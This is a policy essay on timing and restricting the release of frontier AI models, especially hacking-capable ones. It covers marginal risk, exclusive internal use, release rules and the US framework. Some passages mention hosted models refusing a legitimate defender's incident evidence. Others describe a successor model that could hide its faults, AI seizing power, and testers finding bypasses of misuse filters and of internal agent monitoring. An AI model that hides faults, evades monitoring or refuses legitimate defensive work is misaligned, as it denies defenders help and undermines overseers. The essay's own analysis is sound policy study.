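A developer can argue that its release makes no difference because attackers already have something as good. This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do. Mistral could make it about Large 4, which scored 51% on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, a test of the ability to find, reproduce and patch flaws. According to Mistral's published figures, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) scored higher, and people could already download both.

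Commey works out the case where a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model doesn't change what that state can do, so its attacks drop out of the comparison. Releasing the model with safeguards does more good than controlled access if

b + h − m > ρI

where *b* is the yearly benefit to ordinary users, *h* is the harm that defenders prevent each year with the model, *m* is the yearly harm from extra opportunistic misuse, and *I* is the one-time cost of being unable to recall the weights. The discount rate ρ converts that one-time cost into a yearly one. Suppose *b* is $10 million, *h* is $30 million, *m* is $25 million and *I* is $40 million. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.35, the left side is $15 million and the right side is $14 million, so release is slightly better. If misuse cost $27 million a year, it would be slightly worse. Even when the most dangerous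 attacker gains nothing, the answer can depend on how many casual attackers the release helps.

The argument also holds only if the existing model is truly equivalent, which test scores alone can't establish. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, whereas a compressed version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's recent chips, so two models with the same score can be available to very different numbers of people. Models also differ in their safeguards. In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests and DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused about 51%. A skilled attacker can remove either model's safeguards, but somebody who only types requests will get much more help from V4-Pro.

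A larger problem arises when many developers use the argument in turn. Suppose eight developers, one after another, each publish a model 10% more capable than the best open model. Each judges that its release adds little, and is right about its own step. But after the eighth release, open models are 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times as capable as at the start, and nobody has assessed an increase of more than 10%. Open models can therefore pass a dangerous level of capability without any single developer appearing responsible.

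The least cautious developer can also set the standard for everyone else. Özcan and colleagues point to Anthropic, which warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated open model, R1, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks at about the same time. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so this doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous. But if it was, Anthropic could have cited R1 as a reason to publish Opus 4, and the next developer could then have cited both models.

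The reasoning is even weaker when the equally capable model isn't public yet. Suppose two developers have similar unreleased models, and each expects the other to publish within a month. Each can claim that releasing now only brings the danger forward by a few weeks. If both act on that claim, both models become public, even though both might have stayed private if the developers had waited. A developer can avoid this mistake by comparing its model only with those whose weights people can already download.

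Developers could detect when small steps add up by comparing each release with two baselines: the best open model today and the best open model on a fixed earlier date. The first comparison shows what the release adds, and the second shows the total increase since that date. But if open models have already become dangerous, one developer holding back will prevent very little. A limit on the total increase works only if most of the capable developers accept it, including those in other countries.

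### Tying release to tested risk

Developers could instead decide based on what the model can do and how well people can prevent the harm, regardless of how it ranks against other models. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers give wider access as they demonstrate greater safety. Most models could have open weights. If a model crosses a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could let only approved researchers download it, much as only vetted researchers can use the records in medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

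Unlike a rule based on rank, this approach lets developers open a harmless model on the first day, even if it is the best in the world, and keep a dangerous one restricted after newer models have overtaken it. An approved user could leak a downloaded file, so the sandbox is safer for the most dangerous models.

Someone has to show that a model is safe enough to release, which is difficult. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A test may miss a dangerous skill because the testers gave the model poor tools or didn't retrain it the way an attacker would.

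AI Frontiers also favours outside testing before release, with developers sharing the results with government institutes and recording the reasons for their decision. But it would permit release unless there was good evidence of unacceptable danger, while Özcan and colleagues would permit it only with credible evidence that people can manage the risk. This difference matters because tests of many powerful models will neither prove them dangerous nor come close to proving them safe. Developers could release those models under the first standard but would have to hold them back under the second.

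It makes sense to vary the burden of proof with the damage a mistake could do. If a model might help somebody deface websites, a developer can release it after ordinary testing and rely on other defences. The developer should have to make a stronger case for releasing a model that might help somebody start an epidemic, because it can't withdraw the weights if the tests missed something.

Developers can make the tests more informative by specifying the type of attacker beforehand. Zhang suggests describing each attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money and available time. The claim that a model does not help with biological weapons is almost impossible to test. Whether it helps a biology graduate with $50,000, a basic laboratory and six months is still hard to answer, but two teams could at least test the same thing and compare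 their results. A developer can also repeat the test when the attacker's options change, such as when running models becomes much cheaper.

Özcan and colleagues accept that models could become too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Lagging release would make the same models public as soon as a better model existed.

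## Checking what a long exclusive period costs

A restriction that keeps a capability from attackers also keeps it from most other people, while the developer goes on using it. Developers rarely mention these drawbacks when they announce a restriction, but each has signs that outsiders can look for.

| Cost | Sign that it is growing |
|---|---|
| The developer pulls ahead by using the capability itself | Its products and new models arrive sooner than its plans or past pace would suggest |
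| A few people gain power that nobody outside can check | Few people have access, and outsiders can't examine the model or how the company uses it |
| Defenders outside the chosen group go without | Genuine defenders meet refusals, wait for approval or make do with a weaker model |
| Society meets a larger jump on release day | The best public model falls further behind the best internal one on the same test |

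### The developer's own use

On September 5, 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, posted on X that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had just released, was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months, from the middle of 2027 to DevDay, its developer conference. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the post.

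The post is good evidence of what a senior manager believed, but it doesn't tell us much about how much OpenAI gained from exclusivity. Sottiaux was praising a product his company had just put on sale, and he mentioned only some plans. OpenAI says its staff got Astra "weeks before launch", so they can't already have saved the full six months. To ship a project in four months instead of ten, people would have to work 2.5 times as fast, and they would do most of that work after the launch, when rivals could use Astra too. Only what OpenAI achieved in the weeks before the launch counts as a downside of exclusivity.

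The best independent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August 12 and October 29. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result: on Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain. The index may also exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

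The estimate was 1.7 before METR included models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

These figures measure how fast Anthropic is moving, but not how much of its speed comes from exclusivity, since its rivals also use AI. Measuring that would require comparing work done with Anthropic's best internal model to work done with the best model a rival can buy. The closest thing to such a comparison is a set of informal staff polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months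 earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and programmers feeling 12 times as productive doesn't mean the company moves 12 times as fast.

The time between internal use and release is easier to establish.

| Model | Time inside the company | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 6 months | Public release |
| o1 | 10 months | OpenAI revealed it |
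| Mythos Preview | At least 6 weeks | Announcement and access for partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Weeks" | Public release |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | More than 3 months after training ended | Still unreleased on November 5, 2026 |

The GPT-4 figure comes from *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and the Mythos Preview figure comes from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The o1 figure comes from *How useful is the information you get*, which argues that competition has since shortened these gaps, so AI company staff now learn about new capabilities not much sooner than anyone else.

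A shorter gap can still contain more progress. At 1.9 times the old pace, three months of internal use bring as much progress as nearly six months used to. The gap in ability seems to have been small in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An automated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19. But Mythos Preview counted as publicly documented by then, even though the public couldn't use it.

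Researchers expect the gap to grow once models can do AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only 20% expected a public release. One thought companies would sell cheaper models distilled from a stronger one they never released.

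The risk to liberty depends on whether a developer's private lead grows faster than others can catch up. Suppose an exclusive model makes its developer's research 20% faster than its rivals'. Five months of exclusivity then add one month to the developer's lead. If rivals make up less than one month of that lead after each release, the lead grows with every model, even though each exclusive period is short.

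### Power in the hands of a few

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that companies often give their own staff "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. An employee may therefore be able to do more with a hacking model than any vetted partner can. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes misuse by insiders among the dangers of internal models, and notes that outsiders can see little of how companies use them.

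Exclusivity also gives a developer power over other companies. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. A company in that position buys its tools from a competitor that can keep the newest ones for itself.

Someone who steals a model during its exclusive period gains power in the same way, because the thief and the developer have it and most defenders have nothing comparable. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that to reach the front of the field, a foreign government has to steal a model while it is still internal. Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The fifth is meant to stop the world's best attackers.

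Outside inspection could limit this power without helping attackers, but so far it depends on the companies' cooperation. METR let any company withdraw from its early 2026 exercise without telling the public. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither firmly defensible nor central, and acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its choices. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), replied that the material was commercially sensitive and could have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

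In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement between METR and Anthropic without the data. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, won't make the data available to them. It requires confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but not the test results behind them, and has no independent check.

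Charnock and colleagues suggest facts that a company could disclose without revealing its methods: roughly how many employees can use an unreleased model and how senior they are, how its abilities differ from those of public models, and what share of the company's internal AI use it accounts for. They acknowledge that a large shift towards internal use might push rivals to do the same, so they would give the most sensitive figures to regulators or auditors in private.

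### Defenders outside the chosen group

Commey describes a July 2026 intrusion after which hosted models refused to process Hugging Face's evidence, so its staff used an open model instead. Hugging Face was clearly a legitimate defender, and the models refused its requests when it most needed help.

The case is weaker evidence against exclusive periods than it first appears. The hosted models were already on sale, and their filters stopped Hugging Face. It could have met the same refusals even if no developer had ever kept a model exclusive, and an approved account with looser filters might have solved the problem. The case also doesn't show that the refusals let the attackers do more damage, or that open weights help defenders in general. Hugging Face had the engineers and computers to run a large model itself, but many hospitals and small businesses don't have them, and attackers could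 download the same model.

The case does show that a filter can stop defenders as well as attackers. Commey models the two effects separately, with safeguards reducing defensive value by a share *f* and casual misuse by a share *δ*. Suppose that without safeguards a model would let defenders prevent $30 million of harm a year and let casual attackers cause $25 million, for a net benefit of $5 million. A filter that stops 80% of the misuse and 40% of the defensive work raises the net benefit to $13 million. If it stops the same share of misuse but 90% of the defensive work, the result is a net loss of $2 million. For the kind of work Hugging Face was trying to do, *f* was close to 100%.

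Commey also explains that a developer can't make up for excluding most defenders by serving a few very well, because additional maintainers cover software, languages and legal systems that more copies of one security team's workflow would not reach. A developer could report how many applicants it turned down, how long the others waited, and how often a filter blocked work that a reviewer later judged to be defensive. A long queue of hospitals and software maintainers would be better evidence of the harm from restricting access than one well-publicised refusal.

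### A larger jump when release comes

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, makes the fullest case against holding models back. Its author worries most that an AI system will seize power for itself or for a small group of people.

The essay's argument begins with a developer using a new model internally for AI research, where it helps build a more capable successor. The successor's goals depend heavily on the model that helped build it, so a safety check just before its public release comes too late. By then, the successor may be able to hide its faults, and competition will push the developer to release it anyway. Meanwhile, the delay has left the public and most politicians with an outdated idea of what AI can do. The essay therefore recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows development and internal use. For models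 that can automate AI research, it favors a public release before the developer uses them for that research.

On misuse by people, the essay's answer depends on the time horizon.

| Horizon | Effect of delay on misuse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks to months | Probably reduces it | Attackers have to wait for the first seriously dangerous models |
| About one to five years | Unclear | Gradual releases teach people about the risks and bring in more defenders, but they also help attackers |
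| Longer | Probably increases it | The worst threats may come from technology that future AI invents, so general preparedness matters more than any particular defence |

The concession in the first row covers most of the exclusive periods that developers have used for hacking models, so the essay is a stronger objection to permanent secrecy than to a defender-first window of a few months. Its author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But that is a very high bar for delaying a hacking model, since a series of attacks on hospitals would fall far below it and still be a good reason to wait.

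The essay also argues that a sudden release is harder to adapt to than a gradual one. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task that models can handle doubles every 5.7 months. At that rate, if a developer releases a model every three months, each release handles tasks about 1.4 times as long as the last. If it holds everything back for a year, the next release handles tasks 4.3 times as long. People then have to deal all at once with changes they could have handled one at a time.

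How much this matters depends on what the developer holds back. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 held back mainly hacking, so hacking was the main capability left to jump later. Publishing test results also makes the jump less surprising, though the author doubts that reports or access for a few partners can replace people's own experience of using a model.

The developer may not control when the jump happens either. Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it at writing exploits, so defenders outside Anthropic's programmes faced GLM-5.3 without having practised on Mythos Preview.

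### Unpublished safety research

Critics also accuse AI companies of holding back safety research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. That July, Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished. But a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control very advanced AI, said the team had mostly been free to publish.

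It seems clear that companies have useful safety research they haven't published, but much less clear that they are hiding it for profit. DeepMind's embargo applied to strategic papers in general. Researchers also have ordinary reasons not to publish. Writing a paper takes time away from the next project, and many results are too small to be worth writing up. Some safety work is dangerous to share, such as a new way around a model's safeguards. Some also improves capabilities. For example, a better method of supervising a model on difficult tasks also makes the model more useful.

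These reasons are much weaker when a technique mainly protects people, because keeping it secret delays hardly any attackers. Suppose one company has a filter that would prevent five serious cases of misuse a month at a rival. If the company keeps the filter secret for six months, the rival will have 30 more cases.

Sharing a technique privately can also improve it. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in the UK and US non-public versions of their misuse filters. The testers found ways around them, including some that worked on almost any request, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters. In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

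The sign of unnecessary secrecy is a long gap between when a company starts relying on a protective technique and when other developers can use it. A gap of a few weeks may be the time needed to write the paper. If the gap lasts a year, while the same company quickly publishes results that make its products look good, a commercial motive is more likely. However, a strict duty to publish could backfire if companies responded by funding less safety work or calling it something else.

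### Replies in favour of a long restriction

The best reason to accept these drawbacks is that a developer can lift a restriction at any time but can't recall published weights. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working one-click exploits for Firefox from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Because the model's weights are public, Z.ai can't withdraw it from anyone who wants to use it this way.

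Suppose, as an invented example, that publishing a model's weights has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of damage, and that three more months of testing would determine whether it would. Waiting costs defenders and other users $50 million a month. The developer should wait, because it avoids an expected loss of $200 million at a cost of $150 million. But if somebody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, the damage happens anyway. If replication takes 5.5 months on average and occurs at a constant rate, the chance of that within three months is about 42%. The expected saving then falls to $116 million, which is less than the cost of waiting. Even an irreversible risk therefore doesn't justify waiting indefinitely when rivals are close to matching the model.

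Irreversibility is also mainly an argument against publishing weights, because a developer can restrict hosted access again. Many of the benefits the essay claims for public release, such as wider awareness and a smaller jump, come with hosted access too. A developer can therefore accept much of the essay's argument and open hosted access early, while withholding the weights for much longer. Defenders who can't send their evidence to an outside server would still be unable to use the capability on it.

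Supporters of restriction can also argue that a public release speeds up everyone's AI research. Rivals can use the model to do research or train their own models on its outputs, which shortens the time before more dangerous systems appear and reduces the lead of a developer that may be more careful. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public deployment, though its guess is that the benefits still outweigh it. Anthropic has begun trying to stop people from using its public models for advanced AI research, which would reduce the problem without withholding the whole model.

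A careful developer's lead helps in the way Bostrom argues only if the developer uses it to slow down when necessary. The evidence from Anthropic is not encouraging. Dario Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down in September, during the same 11 weeks in which METR was finding that his company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic can reasonably answer that it can't slow down alone without losing its lead, but in that case the lead isn't making it much more cautious.

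## Writing the release rule and keeping to it

A developer under pressure can easily find a reason to release a month early or wait another month. If it publishes its release rule before the model is ready, outsiders can later compare what it did with what it promised.

Many developers already publish part of such a rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 companies. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and nine give conditions for halting a release. But METR does not list a time limit on restrictions among the common elements.

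### What to write down

The developer should name both the capability and the people it could help. In METR's comparison, Anthropic had one threshold for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or similar weapons, and a higher one for a model that could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. OpenAI's threshold for novices compared the model's help with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that doesn't rise each time a rival releases a stronger model.

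For a hacking model, the developer could define the dangerous capability as enabling an attacker with $1,000 and no experience writing exploits to turn known browser flaws into working exploits in at least 10% of attempts. It would then set a first review date and list the events that would trigger an earlier review.

| Event | What it changes | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes an open model that reaches the named score | Attackers no longer need the developer's model | Give the capability to every verified defender, and reconsider the weights |
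| An existing open model becomes much cheaper to run | More attackers can afford a substitute | Repeat the test on that model with the attacker's budget |
| Defenders install patches sooner than expected | The restriction protects less | Hold the review early |
| Defenders miss their repair targets | More time may not help by itself | Pay for repairs or add defenders before extending |
| Somebody steals the weights | At least one attacker has the capability | Warn defenders and widen their access at once |

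Outsiders will rarely hear of a theft unless the developer discloses it, so the developer should promise in advance to tell its partners and the government within days.

At each review, the developer should update the estimates in Commey's model: how soon each group could find a substitute, how much a release would add, and how much the filters hinder attackers and defenders. Commey also suggests counting the users who would gain access for the first time.

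The people who sell the model shouldn't decide whether to extend the restriction. A committee of the board could decide, once an outside evaluator has repeated the capability test and counted the repairs. Each extension should last weeks rather than a year, and the committee should publish its reasons, leaving out any details that would help attackers.

### A date, an event or a renewal

A fixed calendar date is the easiest rule for defenders to plan around, but it doesn't reflect what the developer learns after setting it. A developer can also get around it by starting the countdown late or by releasing a weakened version of the model to meet the deadline.

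An event trigger responds to new information, but whoever defines the event can make it easy or hard to reach. Suppose a developer promises to open access once defenders have repaired 10,000 flaws. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic could have met the target with those fixes alone, even if the volunteers who maintain open-source software had repaired nothing. The event may also never happen, which would leave the restriction in place permanently.

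The third option is a restriction that lapses on a set date unless the committee renews it on fresh evidence. The developer then has to keep justifying the restriction. It can still game the rule by treating renewal as a formality, or by skipping the tests so that a restriction it finds expensive lapses. The developer should therefore have to run the tests before that date, whether or not it wants a renewal.

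On November 30, 2026, Anthropic set a renewable date for training a model, though not for releasing one. Amodei announced that the company had pushed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Training goes ahead unless he does. But Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether an extension was necessary or just convenient.

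For most hacking capabilities, a renewable date with a named test is the best of these options. The events in the table should bring the review forward, but they shouldn't lift the restriction by themselves, because an open model with the same score may still be harder to use.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer's internal model first reaches the hacking threshold on January 1. Rivals need 5.5 months on average to match it and publish the weights, and selected defenders need 4.8 months to put protection in place. The developer needs 10 months of sales to recover its costs, the starting estimate of how long OpenAI needed for GPT-5.

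| Step | What sets the date | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | Defence time, counted back from the replication lag | January 15 (January 22 at the latest) |
| Public hosted access, hacking blocked | Tests of the filters | February 1 |
| Public hosted access, hacking allowed | Defence time | June 10 |
| Open weights | Replication lag | About June 17, if an equal open model exists by then |

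Partner access is the most urgent step. The average substitute arrives around June 17, so partners who need 4.8 months have to start by January 22. If the developer kept the model inside the company for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, partners would finish on average in early July, three weeks too late.

The developer can open public access with hacking requests blocked as soon as the filters hold up in testing, regardless of the three durations. The developer then starts earning money from everything else the model can do. It can allow hacking requests on June 10, when the average partner has finished. Open weights have to wait until an equally capable open model is available, because the developer can't take them back.

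Cost recovery is the longest of the three durations, but it doesn't set any of these dates. With sales starting on February 1, the developer breaks even on December 1. If the substitute halves its profit in June, it breaks even the following May. The developer has no duty to publish the weights before then, but it shouldn't call the last 11 months of that wait a safety measure.

The dates in the table are averages, and half-finished repairs or an early rival could make any of them wrong. If defenders finish repairs at a constant rate, they will have completed only 63% by June 10. If substitutes also arrive at a constant rate, there is a 62% chance that somebody will have one by then. The first review should therefore come much sooner, for example on April 1, when the developer can expect about 41% of repairs to be complete and the chance of a substitute is about 42%.

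Suppose the April review finds that defenders have completed only 10% of repairs. At that rate the average repair takes about two years, and by June 17 they will have completed about 19%. Extending the restriction would gain very little, and the developer would do better to spend money on repairs. Anthropic's ledger suggests that this is realistic for software that volunteers maintain.

The result also depends on the replication lag. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, which would give partners more time. But GLM-5.3 took 129 days to come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. With that lag, even partners who started on January 1 would finish about two weeks late. A developer that isn't sure which figure applies should plan for the shorter one, since giving partners access early has little downside for it.

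### When a repair is slow or impossible

Some weaknesses have a known fix that takes much longer than 4.8 months to install. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Newer "post-quantum" encryption standards don't share these weaknesses, but every organisation has to move its own systems to the new standards.

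OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to take several years over their own move and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If they finish at the end of June, the move will have taken almost seven months from the statement. Nobody knows how soon others will find the same weaknesses, but if the average lag is 5.5 months, the chance that somebody will find them in that time is about 71%. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently, so a third could too. Most organisations will move more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move.

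The companies and US agencies say the discoveries are not an immediate threat, though outsiders can't check this without the details. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public can't tell how much of the replication lag has passed. They have a good reason for secrecy, but a developer in this position could tell an auditor the dates in confidence. It should also tie its review to how many important systems have moved, because a review date based on ordinary patches would come far too early.

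A biological capability may have no fix at all. If protection takes five years instead of 4.8 months, the June 10 date in the worked case moves back by more than four and a half years. The other steps change too:

- Only the few researchers who need the dangerous part of the capability get partner access.
- The public can use the hosted model, but its filters block that part with no planned end date.
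- The developer publishes weights only for a version that never learned the capability.

An equally capable open model should still trigger a review, but the developer has to test whether the people named in the rule could use it. A state laboratory might be able to use a model that a novice couldn't run. Even if novices could use the first open model, a second with weaker safeguards or lower running costs might help more of them.

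A biological restriction should stay in place unless the committee lifts it, unlike a hacking restriction, which lapses unless the committee renews it. The committee should still meet regularly, partly to check whether the filters are blocking useful medical research.

### Why competition brings releases forward

A developer that keeps to a careful rule may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) studies this problem as a game between two companies. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and Qi describes it as preliminary and incomplete.

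In the game, each company's model becomes better and safer the longer the company works on it, but the gains get smaller over time. A company that releases at time *t* earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts later profit, v(q(t)) is what customers would pay for a model of quality q(t), and *s* is its share of the market. Whoever releases first gets the larger share.

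In Qi's main example, the first company to release gets 70% of the market. If both companies waited until time 2.40 (the units are arbitrary), each would earn about 0.36. But a company that expects its rival to wait until then can earn about 0.50 by releasing just before it. The rival can reason the same way, so the release date keeps getting earlier. The companies end up releasing at 0.38, when each earns only 0.15 and the models have reached 32% of the best possible quality. The best release time for society would be 2.64, when the models would have reached 93%. Adding more competitors makes the release even earlier.

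Suppose the government makes each company wait 0.19 between announcing a finished model and releasing it. Qi assumes that companies have to stop improving a model once they announce it. They announce at 0.19 so they can still release at 0.38, and the public gets a model at 17% of the best quality instead of 32%. A minimum standard avoids this, because announcing early doesn't help a company meet it. If the government required 93%, both companies would have to keep working until their models reached that level.

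Qi acknowledges that a waiting period backfires only when competition is intense, companies gain their advantage by announcing first, and they can't improve the model while they wait. The last condition doesn't always hold. Mistral kept training Large 4 during the three weeks before it published the weights, and the model improved considerably.

The game also assumes that a better model is always safer. That makes sense when the danger is unreliable answers or weak safeguards, but a model that writes exploits can do more damage as it improves. The game leaves out the time that a waiting period gives defenders to repair their software. For a hacking model, a minimum standard should therefore cover safeguards and repairs, and the regulator has to define it clearly. Qi notes that the EU has struggled to agree on technical standards for its AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely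 may turn into a delay.

### How a voluntary commitment lapses

Companies in Qi's game can also solve the problem themselves by promising to wait, as long as each can see what the other does and punish a broken promise. In the main example, this works almost as well as a minimum standard. If nobody can punish a broken promise, both companies ignore their promises.

A developer can drop a promise without breaking its policy by rewriting the policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to stop building larger models, or to hold back new ones, if its safety work couldn't keep up with what they could do. It removed the promise in February 2026. Qi quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. All 12 companies in METR's comparison had provisions for updating their policies.

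Qi treats the change as direct confirmation of the game's predictions, which puts too much weight on one company's decision. Anthropic also showed more restraint later in the year, without the pledge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. These steps may do more for safety than the old pledge did, but Anthropic can reverse them just as freely, so defenders and rivals can't rely on them.

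A developer can make its rule harder to abandon by promising that any change will apply only to later models, not to the one it is about to sell. It could also write the review date into its contracts with partners, who could then sue if it skipped the review.

### What the US framework adds

Government can check whether a developer keeps its promises, and it can bind rivals to the same rule. So far, the US government has mainly offered to check promises. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after concern about Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up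 to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

The 30 days were a compromise. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that an early draft allowed up to 90 days, while companies wanted 14. The order's text puts the window before partner access, not before public release as news reports often say, and this makes a big difference to defenders. In the worked case, a full 30-day window starting on January 1 would delay partners until January 31. They would finish on average on June 26, nine days after the average substitute arrived. The government could make up for this delay by starting repairs during the 30 days. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing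 patches, which could help with the repair backlog that Glasswing exposed.

Outsiders can't judge how well the framework works, because the White House has kept it secret. The White House met its August 1 deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely left out when companies previewed it. Classifying the hacking tests makes sense, since attackers could learn from them. It is harder to see why the procedure must be secret, especially when it gives officials a say in which companies get early access (Tom's Hardware,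 *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

Officials have also gone beyond the order. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that, later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. A developer can't easily plan a release around informal requests like this one.

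In Qi's terms, the framework is a short waiting period without a minimum standard. It is less likely to backfire than the waiting period in the game, because the order doesn't stop developers from improving a model during the 30 days. But the order doesn't require them to fix anything the government finds.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September adds outside auditors and independent board committees. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027. The accord deals with how models behave, but a company could have the same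 auditor and committee review its release rule.

Amodei has proposed something much closer to a minimum standard. He wants a law that requires independent testing and lets regulators block a release, or even internal use, if the risk is unacceptable. A careful developer would then have less reason to fear that an American rival would release first. But an American regulator couldn't stop a developer such as Z.ai from publishing weights in China, so the careful developer would still have to revisit its decision if an equally capable open model came out.
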